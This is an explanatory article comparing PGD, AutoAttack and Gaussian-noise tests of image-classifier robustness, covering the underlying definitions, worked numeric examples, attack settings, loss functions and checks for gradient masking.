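# Comparing AutoAttack, PGD and Gaussian noise as robustness tests for image classifiers

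## What a robustness score measures

An image classifier is a computer program, almost always a neural network, that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of classes, such as "frog" or "truck". Its robustness is its ability to keep giving the right class after a small change to the picture. Researchers can test this with an attack, which is a search for the small change that does the most harm. The most common attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), alters the image in many small steps that push the model towards a mistake. AutoAttack runs four attacks one after another. Researchers can instead add random Gaussian noise, which resembles the grain in a photograph taken in poor light, and count the mistakes. Each test produces a percentage of images classified correctly, but PGD and AutoAttack estimate a different quantity from the noise test, and the two kinds of estimate go wrong in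 different ways.

### Images, logits and accuracy

An image classifier receives each image as a list of numbers. Most published tests use one of two collections of photographs, CIFAR-10 or ImageNet. CIFAR-10 has ten classes and a test set of 10,000 images, each 32 by 32 pixels. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so an image consists of 3,072 numbers, which testers usually scale to between 0 and 1. The usual version of ImageNet has 1,000 classes and much larger photographs. A typical model receives a crop of 224 by 224 pixels, or about 150,000 numbers.

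The classifier is a function f that takes such a list x and returns one raw score, called a logit, for each class. The predicted class is the one with the highest logit. Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test images for which the predicted class is the true class. This is top-1 accuracy, which is what "accuracy" means without further qualification. Top-k accuracy counts an image as correct if the true class has one of the k highest logits. Researchers often also report top-5 accuracy on ImageNet, where many of the classes are dog breeds.

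### The size of a perturbation

A perturbation δ is the list of numbers added to an image's pixel values, and its size depends on the norm used to measure it. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The perturbation budget ε is the largest perturbation size that an attack may use, in a stated norm.

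A perturbation budget means little unless its norm is stated. ℓ∞ budgets are often written as fractions like 8/255 because image files usually store each value as one of 256 levels. A budget of 8/255 lets the attack change every value by up to eight levels, or about 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the attack changes all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by the full amount, the perturbation has an ℓ2 length of 1.74. An ℓ2 budget of 0.5 limits that length instead, so the attack could change a single pixel value by 0.5 or every value by 0.009.

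Gaussian noise has no budget. The tester adds an independent random number to each pixel value, drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ, the noise level, so single values can change by much more than σ. The total length of the noise, however, is almost always close to σ√n, where n is the number of dimensions. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) calculates that noise with σ = 0.1 has a typical length of about 5.54 on CIFAR-10. That is about eleven times an ℓ2 budget of ε = 0.5, so a σ smaller than ε does not necessarily mean a smaller perturbation.

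### Two quantities behind the three tests

Ford and colleagues define both kinds of robustness through the error set E, which is the set of all inputs that the model gets wrong. This needs an assumption about what "wrong" means for an altered image, and the usual one is that a small perturbation leaves the true class as it was: a frog with faint noise on it is still a frog. Write d(x, E) for the distance from an image x to the nearest point of E. Worst-case robustness at budget ε is then

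$$\Pr_{x}\big(d(x,E) > \varepsilon\big),$$

the probability that a randomly chosen natural image has no error within distance ε. Noise robustness at level σ is

$$\Pr_{x,\,\eta}\big(x+\eta \notin E\big), \qquad \eta \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I),$$

the probability that a natural image x with random noise η added to it falls outside E.

For a single image, the worst-case quantity is binary. The image fails if at least one point within the budget is misclassified, regardless of how many others are. The noise quantity is a proportion between 0 and 1. Zhao (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning*, distinguishes between whether an error exists within a given distance and what share of random perturbations are errors.

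Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a model still classifies correctly after a stated attack. Noise accuracy is the share it classifies correctly after random noise of a stated strength. An image that the model misclassifies unperturbed fails the worst-case test at every budget, so robust accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy. Noise accuracy can in principle exceed it, since noise sometimes moves a misclassified image into the right class. Plotting robust accuracy against the budget ε gives the robustness curve, which starts at the clean accuracy and cannot rise as ε grows. A published score is usually the robust accuracy at a single ε.

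The quantity a user should care about depends on where the perturbations come from. Zhao argues that the proportion of errors is the more practical measure in benign settings, where keeping the risk below an acceptable threshold is enough, and that the worst case is the measure for security. This seems right but incomplete. Ford and colleagues add that a model that still makes errors in random noise is not secure against an attacker either, so the noise result also matters for security.

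### An example with two pixels

We can picture an image with only two pixel values as a point in a square. Suppose both values are 0.5, and model A classifies this image correctly but misclassifies images inside a disc of radius 0.01 centred at (0.55, 0.5), and nowhere else. The nearest error is then at (0.54, 0.5), a distance of 0.04 from the original image.

Gaussian noise with σ = 0.1 has about a 0.44% chance of landing in the disc, because the disc has an area of about 0.00031 and the probability density of the noise there is about 14. Model A is therefore right on more than 99.5% of noisy copies. But an attacker with a budget of 0.05 can make it fail every time by changing one pixel value by slightly more than 0.04.

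Model B, by contrast, makes an error whenever the first pixel value exceeds 0.7. Its nearest error is 0.2 away, so the same attacker cannot reach it. Yet it misclassifies about 2.3% of the noisy copies, five times as many as model A, because its errors fill a whole strip of the square. Model A therefore scores better on the noise test and model B on the worst-case test, and both results are correct.

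The gap is wider for real images because they have thousands of dimensions, so a random direction hardly ever lines up with the most harmful one. It can be large even without small, isolated pockets of error. If a classifier has a flat boundary and misclassifies 1% of noisy copies of a CIFAR-10 image at σ = 0.1, a formula from Ford and colleagues implies that the nearest error is more than twenty times closer to the image than a typical noisy copy is.

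Measurements on trained networks show the same thing on a larger scale. In *PRBench*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested an ordinary CIFAR-10 network (a ResNet-18, a standard mid-sized design) with a clean accuracy of 94.85%. Its accuracy was 0.0% under AutoAttack and 97.64% under random noise (uniform, not Gaussian) that moved each pixel value by up to 0.03. The noise result is higher than the clean accuracy only because it covers just the images that the model classifies correctly without noise. Over all test images, accuracy under noise is roughly 92.6%, which is still excellent, even though an attacker can defeat the model on practically every image.

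### Adversarial training and RobustBench

The main remedy for that zero is adversarial training, which means training the model on images that an attack has perturbed. As a formula it is a minimum over a maximum:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big(\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(x+\delta,\,y;\,\theta)\Big).$$

Here θ is the model's weights, y is the true class, and L is the loss, which is large when the model does badly. At each training step, an attack (usually PGD) approximates the inner maximum by searching for the perturbation within the budget that raises the loss most. Training then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed image.

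Zhang and colleagues also trained the same ResNet-18 against a ten-step PGD attack with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. Compared with ordinary training, this raised its accuracy under AutoAttack from 0.0% to 46.34%, but lowered its clean accuracy from 94.85% to 83.83% and lengthened each pass through the training data from 3 seconds to 30. Its score under the uniform noise also rose, to 99.63% of the images it classified correctly without noise. But it classified fewer images correctly without noise, so the share of all test images it got right both with and without noise was about 83.5%, below the ordinary model's 92.6%. The choice of denominator alone can therefore change which model scores higher under weak noise.

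Most comparisons of such models refer to RobustBench, a public leaderboard that ranks robust image classifiers by their accuracy under AutoAttack. An ordinary CIFAR-10 model appears there as a baseline, with 94.78% clean accuracy and 0.00% robust accuracy. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, collected the 186 robust models on the leaderboard's four main tracks and averaged their scores. (CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes.)

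| Track | Norm and budget | Models | Mean clean accuracy | Mean robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 98 | 87.49% | 53.44% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 0.5 | 20 | 91.79% | 76.36% |
| CIFAR-100 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 38 | 66.61% | 32.12% |
| ImageNet | ℓ∞, 4/255 | 30 | 73.12% | 46.69% |

The most robust model on the first track reaches 93.6% clean and 75.28% robust accuracy, so the best entries are far ahead of the average. Scores from different tracks are not comparable. The higher robust accuracy in the second row is due at least as much to a weaker threat as to better models.

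*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) generally limits its leaderboard to classifiers that have non-zero gradients with respect to their input, give the same output each time for the same image, and do not run an optimisation loop while classifying. Defences that break these rules often make attacks fail without making the model much more robust. This problem is generally called gradient masking, where the gradients become useless to an attack although harmful perturbations still exist. *RobustBench* also keeps separate leaderboards for common corruptions such as blur and noise, where the score is a plain average over the corrupted images and no attacker is involved.

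### Why an attack gives only an upper estimate

An attack succeeds when it finds an adversarial example, which *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) defines as a point within distance ε of the original image, with all pixel values in the valid range, that the model assigns to a wrong class. A success is conclusive because anyone can run the model on the altered image and see the wrong answer. A failed attack may mean that no adversarial example exists or that the search missed one, and robust accuracy counts both cases in the model's favour.

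Model A from the two-pixel example shows how an attack can miss an error within the allowed range. Suppose the loss rises gently towards the left of the square and is flat on the right, except for a narrow spike at the small disc of errors. An attack that follows the slope will move left and stop at the edge of the square, where the image is still correctly classified. The tester then records the image as robust at ε = 0.05, although an error lies 0.04 away.

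Measured robust accuracy is always an upper estimate of the true worst-case accuracy on the images tested. Similarly, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) note in *Adversarial Frontiers* that an attack that looks for the smallest harmful perturbation returns a distance at least as large as the true minimum. A reader cannot tell from a high robust accuracy alone whether it comes from a strong defence or a weak attack. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026), one Swin-B ImageNet model scores 42.3% under a PGD attack labelled PGD100 and 38.8% under AutoAttack, on the same 1,000 images and with the same budget of 4/255. Its true worst-case accuracy on those images is therefore at most 38.8%, and a better attack might lower the estimate further. Counting an image as robust only if it survives every available attack can also lower the estimate but never raise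 it.

Computing the exact robust accuracy is infeasible for networks of practical size. Croce and colleagues point out that the problem is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer, so no known algorithm solves it in polynomial time. Certification methods give a lower bound by proving, for some images, that no perturbation within the budget causes an error. This bound is often far too low, especially for models that were not trained with certification in mind.

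### Why a noise test has no such bias

A noise test samples inputs at random instead of searching for ones that fool the model. The tester draws N noisy images, runs the model on each and reports the share it gets right. *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (Webb, Rainforth and colleagues, 2018) treats this as estimating a probability by sampling. The estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over repeated tests equals the true probability, and its random error shrinks as N grows. If a model is right on 80% of noisy images, a test with one noisy copy of each of 10,000 images has a standard error of 0.4 percentage points. Adding more noisy copies of the same images reduces the part of that error that comes from the noise, but not the part that comes from using a sample of test images.

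(That second source of error affects attacks too. A robust accuracy of 38.8% on 1,000 images carries a margin of about three points either way as an estimate for ImageNet photographs in general, on top of whatever the attack missed.)

Sampling often misses rare errors. For model A, 100 noisy copies will contain no errors about 64% of the time, and a tester who stopped there might report 100% accuracy. With 1,000 copies, the chance of seeing no errors falls to about 1%. Webb and colleagues note that one observed error proves that errors exist, but a run without errors is only statistical evidence that they are rare. They add that plain sampling needs an impractical number of draws when errors are very rare. Even a perfect estimate of noise accuracy would not bound worst-case accuracy. The ordinary CIFAR-10 model, for example, has 97.64% noise accuracy and 0.0% worst-case accuracy.

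| Test | What the tester searches or samples | What the tester reports | How the report can err |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | Searches within ε of each image, following the gradient of a loss | Robust accuracy: share of images still correct after the attack | Too high if the search misses errors; never too low for the images tested |
| AutoAttack | Searches the same region with four attacks in turn, each applied to the images that survived the earlier ones | Robust accuracy, as for PGD | Too high if all four attacks miss an error; never too low for the images tested |
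| Gaussian noise | Samples random perturbations at noise level σ | Noise accuracy: share of noisy images classified correctly | Too high or too low by chance, less so with more samples; gives no bound on worst-case accuracy |

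## Running a PGD test and checking that it worked

PGD adjusts the pixel values of one image to raise the loss while keeping the network's weights fixed, whereas training adjusts the weights to lower the loss. PGD needs the model's gradients, so it is a white-box attack; a black-box attack uses only the model's outputs.

### The algorithm

The usual ℓ∞ version follows Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. The tester chooses a budget ε, a step size α, a number of steps and a number of restarts, then does the following for each image x with true class y:

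1. Add a random number between −ε and ε to each pixel value, and clip the result to the range from 0 to 1.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixel values. The usual loss is cross-entropy, −log p_y, where p_y is the probability the model gives to the true class.
3. Move every pixel value by α in the direction that raises the loss. Only the sign of the gradient matters here.
4. Clip every pixel value to within ε of its original value, and again to the range from 0 to 1. This is the projection.
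5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for the chosen number of steps, then start again from a new random point.

The image counts as robust only if no run finds a misclassified point. As a formula, one iteration is

$$x^{(t+1)} = \Pi\big(x^{(t)} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x L(x^{(t)},y)\big),$$

where Π is the projection in step 4. For an ℓ2 budget, the attack moves a distance α along the gradient itself, and the projection shrinks any perturbation longer than ε back to length ε.

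Two older attacks are special cases of PGD. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step of size ε from the original image, while the basic iterative method (BIM) takes many steps but has no random start. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) calls BIM and PGD nearly identical and advises against running both as if they were independent tests.

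### Two iterations by hand

Suppose an image has two pixel values, (0.60, 0.95), and a linear classifier has logits z_A = 5x₁ and z_B = 2x₂ + 0.6. The true class is A. Let ε = 0.1 and α = 0.08.

With two classes, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is p_B · (−5, 2), where p_B is the probability of the wrong class. At a random start of (0.64, 0.93), p_B is 0.32 and the gradient is about (−1.6, 0.65). Its signs are minus and plus, so the first step leads to (0.56, 1.01), and clipping to the pixel range gives (0.56, 1.00). The signs stay the same, so the second step leads to (0.48, 1.08). The first value is now 0.12 below its value in the original image, which exceeds the budget. Clipping to the budget and the pixel range gives (0.50, 1.00).

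| Point | Pixel values | Logit A | Logit B | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original image | (0.60, 0.95) | 3.00 | 2.50 | 0.47 |
| Random start | (0.64, 0.93) | 3.20 | 2.46 | 0.39 |
| After step 1 | (0.56, 1.00) | 2.80 | 2.60 | 0.60 |
| After step 2 | (0.50, 1.00) | 2.50 | 2.60 | 0.74 |

After step 2 the model picks class B, so the attack has succeeded. It has also found the worst point in the allowed region, because the first value is at its lower limit and the second is at its upper limit. Finding that point is easy with a linear classifier, whose gradient always points the same way. In a neural network the gradient's direction changes from point to point, so the attack needs many steps and can still end at a local maximum of the loss that isn't the highest in the region.

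### Choosing the settings

The step size α and the number of steps should be chosen together, because a pixel value that starts at one edge of its allowed range has to move 2ε to reach the other. The number of steps times α should therefore be well above 2ε. Mądry and colleagues attacked an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model at ε = 8/255 with a step size of 2/255. Seven steps, which can move a pixel value by at most 14/255, slightly less than the 16/255 needed, gave a robust accuracy of 50.0%. Twenty steps gave 45.8%, and FGSM gave 56.1%.

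A step size of α = ε/4 with 100 steps and five restarts is a reasonable first attempt. Croce and Hein tested step sizes of ε/10, ε/4 and 2ε on 43 models, using the same number of steps and restarts, both with and without momentum, which carries part of each step into the next. A step size of ε/4 with momentum most often gave the lowest accuracy. Five restarts of 100 steps can take 5 million gradient computations on the full CIFAR-10 test set, but the tester can reduce this by dropping each image as soon as one run succeeds.

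Restarts help when only a few starting points lead to an error. If a single run finds an image's error with probability 1%, ten runs find it about 10% of the time and a thousand runs almost always. In *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (2019), raising the number of steps to 100 without restarts lowered one CIFAR-10 model's accuracy only from 57.4% to 57.2%, but 100 steps with 1,000 restarts gave 52.9%. That last figure covers only 1,000 test images, so part of the drop could be due to the choice of images. Mądry and colleagues found that both settings mattered on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. Without restarts, accuracy was 93.2% with 40 steps and 91.8% with 100. With 20 restarts, it was 90.4% and 89.3%. More restarts don't always change how models compare, though. In *Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial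 Robustness* (2025), three restarts made PGD more successful on every model but didn't change the models' order.

The choice of loss can matter much more. Cross-entropy rewards a low probability for the true class, which is not quite the same as a wrong answer. If the true class has probability 0.40 and three others have 0.20 each, the loss is 0.92 and the model is still right. If the true class has 0.49 and one other has 0.51, the loss is only 0.71 but the model is wrong. The Carlini–Wagner (CW) loss avoids this by using the logits directly:

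$$\mathrm{CW} = \max_{i\neq y} z_i - z_y.$$

The CW loss is positive exactly when the model is wrong. In Croce and Hein's comparison, the best fixed-step version of PGD left an average accuracy of 54.84% with cross-entropy and 50.42% with CW. For one CIFAR-10 model with a clean accuracy of 93.52%, PGD left 85.72% with cross-entropy and 0.53% with CW. Cross-entropy is still useful against models that randomise their output, where it helps to keep lowering the true class's probability well past the point where the model is first wrong. The safest test runs PGD with both losses and counts an image as robust only if the model still classifies it correctly under each.

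An untargeted attack succeeds if the model predicts any wrong class, while a targeted attack aims for a particular one. A tester can run the targeted version once for each of several classes and count any success, which forces the search in directions that an untargeted attack may never try. Croce and Hein compared the two using Auto-PGD, a variant of PGD that adjusts its own step size. Nine targets gave a lower accuracy than five untargeted restarts on 35 of 36 models for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, with a gap of more than 12 points in one case, though nine runs also take more computation than five. On MNIST the untargeted attack usually did better. Targeting only one randomly chosen class gives the attack a single way to succeed, so the accuracy comes out higher.

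PGD is therefore a family of attacks. A label such as PGD-10 usually gives the number of steps but not the step size, the loss, the number of restarts or whether the start was random. If one paper reports 50% accuracy under PGD-10 and another reports 47% for a different model under PGD-100, the second model may well be more robust. The model tested by Mądry and colleagues lost 4.2 points just from increasing the number of steps from 7 to 20. Scores are comparable only if both models were tested with the same settings, and even then those settings may work better against one model than the other. Dong, Fu and colleagues, in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness on Image Classification*, found that the ranking of two defences can change with the number of iterations.

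### Why a fixed step size stalls

A signed step moves each pixel value by α, no matter how close it is to its best value. Suppose the loss peaks when a pixel value is 0.013 above its starting point and α is 0.01. The attack moves to 0.01, overshoots to 0.02, and then keeps alternating between the two. A smaller α would get closer to the peak but would explore less of the allowed region in the same number of steps. With α = 2ε, every step moves each pixel value to one edge of its range, so the attack only visits corners of the allowed region.

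Croce and Hein ran PGD with momentum for 1,000 iterations at seven step sizes between ε/100 and 2ε, on adversarially trained MNIST and CIFAR-10 models. The loss tended to level off early and always stayed below what Auto-PGD reached. Extremely small steps delayed the plateau but did not improve the result.

This conflicts to some extent with an argument by Mądry and colleagues. They started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of five images and found that the final losses lay close together, with no outliers. They conjectured that no other attack based on gradients would do much better. But similar final losses only show that the runs stall at a similar height, and there could be higher points that none of them reach. For their own CIFAR-10 model the conjecture holds up well, since Auto-PGD lowered the accuracy only from 44.8% to 44.6%. For other models the choice of step size is decisive,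 and no single value works for all of them:

| CIFAR-10 model, attacked with cross-entropy | α = ε/10 | α = ε/4 | α = 2ε | Auto-PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues, ε = 8/255 | 44.93% | 44.83% | 46.46% | 44.56% |
| Ensemble by Pang and colleagues (2019), ε = 0.02 | 7.27% | 5.96% | 17.23% | 3.53% |
| Feature scattering, by Zhang and Wang (2019), ε = 8/255 | 67.38% | 66.79% | 57.31% | 62.03% |

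The last row is suspicious because PGD works best with the largest step size. Croce and Hein suggest that when this happens, the defence has probably made the gradients misleading, and PGD succeeds only because such large steps amount to an informed random search.

### Why large logits hide errors

The second failure comes from the cross-entropy loss itself. A classifier turns its logits into probabilities with p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j), and the gradient of the loss is then

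$$\nabla_x \mathrm{CE} = (p_y-1)\,\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i\neq y} p_i\,\nabla_x z_i .$$

Because the probabilities add up to 1, 1 − p_y equals the sum of the wrong classes' probabilities, and the formula simplifies to

$$\nabla_x \mathrm{CE} = \sum_{i\neq y} p_i\,\big(\nabla_x z_i - \nabla_x z_y\big).$$

Every term in the gradient is multiplied by the probability of a wrong class. If the true class leads by m logits, each of those probabilities is at most exp(−m), so the gradient shrinks exponentially as the model becomes more confident.

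With exact arithmetic, this would not harm an ℓ∞ attack, which uses only the gradient's sign. But computers usually store these numbers in single precision. Once the lead exceeds about 17, p_y rounds to exactly 1 and the first term of the original formula disappears. At a lead of roughly 100, the other probabilities round to 0. The gradient and its sign are then exactly zero, so the attack stays where it started.

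Multiplying both logits of the two-pixel classifier by 200 doesn't change any of its decisions, because the larger logit is still larger. But at the random start, (0.64, 0.93), the lead grows from 0.74 to 148, and p_B falls to about 10⁻⁶⁴, which rounds to zero in single precision. PGD therefore never leaves that point, and the tester records the image as robust, although the model still misclassifies (0.50, 1.00).

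Croce and Hein found this problem in a published CIFAR-10 network by Atzmon and colleagues. They ran 100 steps of PGD with cross-entropy at ε = 0.031 on 1,000 test images, first on the original model and then with its logits divided by 10, 100 and 1,000. On the original model, nearly every entry of the gradient was zero and the attack had almost no effect. Dividing the logits did not change any of the model's decisions, but the measured robust accuracy dropped sharply.

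The error is large in their results for the full test set. The model's clean accuracy is 81.30%, and PGD with cross-entropy reduced it only to 78.94% at all three step sizes, with or without momentum. Auto-PGD with the same loss did no better. With the CW loss, the same PGD attacks reduced accuracy to between 40.2% and 42.3%. CW avoids the problem because its gradient, ∇z_i − ∇z_y, is not multiplied by a probability. The gradient still depends on the scale of the logits, so an extreme scale could in principle make CW fail too. AutoAttack therefore adds the difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss, in which the scale cancels out.

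### Signs that the attack has failed

Zero gradients are one form of gradient masking. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018) describes three ways in which a model can lose its useful gradients: its designers may remove them, make them too small or add noise to them, and all of this can happen by accident. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) lists five warning signs, each of which is something that a working attack could not produce. *Modeling Adversarial Noise for Adversarial Training* (2021) checked its own CIFAR-10 defence against all five and found none:

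| Check | What a working attack produces | Accuracy of the 2021 defence |
|---|---|---|
| Compare one step with many | Lower accuracy with many steps | 76.81% with 1 step, 44.83% with 40 |
| Raise ε | Steadily falling accuracy | 44.83%, 26.59%, 14.66% and 8.12% at 8, 16, 32 and 64/255 |
| Allow a practically unlimited ε | 0% | 0% |
| Run a black-box attack | Higher accuracy than under the white-box attack | 70.13%, against 44.83% |
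| Try random points on images that survived PGD | No errors | None in 100,000 points |

A PGD test can pass these checks and still overstate robustness. AutoAttack lowered the same model's accuracy to 39.43%, more than five points below the PGD figure. Carlini and colleagues warn that their longer checklist is neither necessary nor sufficient.

The test with a very large ε is the easiest to interpret because the correct result is known in advance. At ε = 0.5, as Mądry and colleagues point out, an attacker can turn any image into uniform grey. The model then gives every image the same class, so its true worst-case accuracy on CIFAR-10 is at most 10%. At ε = 1, the attacker can replace the image with any other, so the accuracy must be zero unless the model always gives the same answer. If the measured accuracy is above these limits, the attack is at fault. *Measuring the False Sense of Security*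 (2022) found this problem with a model trained by Adversarial Interpolation, a published method: PGD did not reduce its accuracy to zero even with an unbounded budget. The method was originally reported to have 68.7% robust accuracy at 8/255, which AutoAttack later reduced to 36.45%.

A black-box attack that beats a white-box one also suggests that the white-box attack isn't working properly, because the white-box attacker has all the same information and more. Dong and colleagues tested an ensemble defence called ADP at ε = 8/255 and measured 12.2% accuracy under BIM, a white-box attack, but 2.4% under NATTACK, a black-box attack that learns where near an image the model is likely to make errors. A standard adversarially trained model showed almost no difference, with 48.3% under BIM and 48.6% under NATTACK. Carlini and colleagues also recommend comparing the attacks image by image, since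 an average can hide images on which only the black-box attack succeeds.

If PGD lowers accuracy more than black-box attacks do, that proves little for models that randomise their output, because the randomness also weakens black-box attacks. Dong and colleagues measured the accuracy of one randomised defence as 23.5% under BIM, a gradient attack similar to PGD, but 48.6% under NATTACK and 79.7% under another black-box attack.

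Two more checks use numbers that PGD computes anyway. The tester can count how many gradient entries are exactly zero on correctly classified images, which would have immediately revealed the problem with the network by Atzmon and colleagues. The tester can also plot the loss and accuracy against the number of steps. If doubling the steps still raises the loss or lowers the accuracy, the attack has not converged and needs more steps. A flat curve is less conclusive, because an attack with a fixed or zero step also produces one.

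### Automatic pre-screening

*AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) presents an open-source testing framework that automates part of this work. Before starting any computationally intensive attacks, Auto-ART checks the model for three signs of masking: an average loss-gradient length above 0.1 over a set of images, a difference of more than 0.15 between white-box and black-box results, and a gradient that changes too much when the tester adds slight noise to the image. It reports masking if at least two are present.

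A separate score, the Robustness Diagnostic Index (RDI), predicts how robust a model is without attacking it. It uses the model's internal representation of 500 images, taken from the layer before the logits:

$$\mathrm{RDI} = \frac{d_{\text{inter}} - d_{\text{intra}}}{d_{\text{inter}}},$$

limited to the range from 0 to 1. Here d_inter is the average distance between the centres of different classes, and d_intra is the average distance of images from their own class centre. A high score means compact, well-separated classes.

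Talluri reports that the full procedure detected masking in 92% of 12 set-ups known to have it, compared with 67% without the gradient-length check. On ten CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench, the rankings by RDI and AutoAttack had a Kendall's τ of 0.82, where 1 means identical order and 0 means no relation. Talluri says screening is about 30 times faster than AutoAttack, but based on the paper's timings for the largest model (14.9 seconds for screening and 5,420 seconds for AutoAttack), it is more than 300 times faster.

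The 92% detection rate should be treated with caution, because it means 11 of 12 set-ups, and Talluri chose the threshold of 0.1 to reach that rate on those same set-ups. The gradient-length check also misses the most familiar kind of masking, vanishing gradients. Their length is near zero, so a model with oversized logits would pass. The check can also raise false alarms. It flagged two of the ten RobustBench models, the two with the lowest robust accuracy. For one of them, trained with a fast adversarial training method by Wong and colleagues, Croce and Hein had measured an accuracy of 45.9% under PGD, 43.2% under AutoAttack and 53.3% under the black-box attack. Those figures show no sign of masking. Auto-ART's screening may help a tester decide which models to examine first, but the tester still needs the large-ε test and the count of zero gradients.

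## Running AutoAttack and knowing its limits

AutoAttack automates most of the choices that a PGD tester makes by hand. The tester supplies the model, images, norm and budget ε, and AutoAttack runs four attacks with fixed settings. Two are versions of Auto-PGD, which adjusts its own step size. The others are FAB, which searches for the smallest change that causes an error, and Square Attack, which uses no gradients. Fixed settings make scores from different papers easier to compare, but they don't suit every defence.

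### Auto-PGD

Auto-PGD adds momentum and a shrinking step size to ordinary PGD. In each iteration it computes a normal PGD step and then mixes it with the previous movement:

$$z^{(k+1)} = \Pi\big(x^{(k)} + \alpha^{(k)} s^{(k)}\big)$$

$$x^{(k+1)} = \Pi\big(x^{(k)} + 0.75\,(z^{(k+1)}-x^{(k)}) + 0.25\,(x^{(k)}-x^{(k-1)})\big)$$

Here α is the step size and Π is the projection, as before. The direction s is the sign of the gradient for an ℓ∞ budget and the gradient scaled to length 1 for an ℓ2 budget. Momentum reduces the back-and-forth movement that stalls a fixed-step attack. For example, if the last iteration raised a pixel value by 0.01 and the step without momentum would lower it by 0.01, the value falls by only 0.005.

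The step size starts at 2ε, the full width of a pixel value's allowed range. Auto-PGD reviews it at checkpoints, which come at fractions p of the planned number of steps:

$$p_0 = 0,\quad p_1 = 0.22,\quad p_{j+1} = p_j + \max(p_j - p_{j-1} - 0.03,\; 0.06).$$

In a run of 100 steps, the checkpoints fall at steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. At each one, Auto-PGD halves the step size if either of these conditions holds:

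1. Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss. In the first 22 steps, at least 17 must raise it.
2. The step size did not change at the last checkpoint, and the highest loss found so far has not risen since then.

The second condition detects runs in which the loss rises for several steps, drops and rises again without exceeding its previous best. After each halving, the search resumes from the best point so far. Three halvings bring the step size to ε/4, which was the best fixed value in the tests described above, and eight bring it to ε/128.

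The checkpoints depend on the planned number of steps, so a 40-step run differs from the first 40 steps of a 100-step run. The first check comes after 9 steps in the shorter run and after 22 in the longer one. Croce and Hein found that longer runs raised the loss more slowly at first but ended with a higher loss.

Across the 43 models from the step-size tests, Auto-PGD beat the best of the six fixed-step versions on 32 models with the cross-entropy loss and on 37 with the CW loss. It lost mostly on the suspicious models for which a step size of 2ε worked best.

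### The DLR loss

AutoAttack runs Auto-PGD with two losses. One is cross-entropy, which can fail when a model's logits are very large. The other is the difference of logits ratio (DLR), which divides the true class's lead by another difference between logits:

$$\mathrm{DLR} = -\,\frac{z_y - \max_{i\ne y} z_i}{z_{\pi_1} - z_{\pi_3}},$$

where π₁ and π₃ are the classes with the highest and third-highest logits. Multiplying every logit by the same positive number multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction equally, so the loss stays the same. Adding the same number to every logit changes neither difference. The table shows this for four classes, A to D, where A is the true class:

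| Logits of A, B, C, D | Cross-entropy | CW | DLR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 3, 1, 0 | 0.15 | −2 | −0.50 |
| The same, times 100 | 0 after rounding | −200 | −0.50 |
| The same, plus 7 | 0.15 | −2 | −0.50 |
| 4, 5, 1, 0 (model is wrong) | 1.33 | 1 | 0.25 |

DLR lies between −1 and 0 when the model is right and is positive when it is wrong. The denominator also steers the search towards points near a change of decision, where the second-highest logit is almost as high as the true class's and the third is much lower.

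The standard version of AutoAttack uses a targeted form, which pushes the image towards a chosen class t:

$$\mathrm{DLR}_t = -\,\frac{z_y - z_t}{z_{\pi_1} - \tfrac12\,(z_{\pi_3}+z_{\pi_4})}.$$

The denominator has to change because t may be the third-ranked class. With the original denominator and class C as the target, the first row of the table would give −(5 − 1)/(5 − 1) = −1. The result would stay at −1 as long as A ranked first and C third, so the attack would have no gradient to follow. The new denominator gives −4/4.5, or about −0.89, which changes with the logits. It also requires the classifier to have at least four classes.

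DLR is safer than CW, though not always better. In Croce and Hein's comparison, CW did up to 21 points worse than DLR on the same model and never more than 5 points better.

### FAB and Square Attack

Unlike PGD, FAB (Fast Adaptive Boundary) looks for the closest misclassified point and then checks whether it lies within ε. In the PGD example with the two-pixel linear classifier, the original image is at (0.60, 0.95) and class A is ahead by 0.5. Lowering the first value and raising the second by the same amount d reduces the lead by 7d, so the boundary would be 0.071 away if pixel values had no upper limit. But the second value can rise by only 0.05 before it reaches 1, so the nearest boundary point is (0.52, 1.00), at a distance of 0.08. A slightly larger change causes an error, and the attack succeeds because 0.08 is less than the budget of 0.1.

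A neural network's boundary is curved, so FAB repeats this calculation. At each iteration, it treats the boundary near the current point as flat, moves towards that flat boundary and pulls the result back towards the original image. It keeps the closest misclassified point it finds. The untargeted version needs the gradient of every logit at each iteration, which is impractical with ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The targeted version avoids this by using only the boundary between the true class and one other class at a time.

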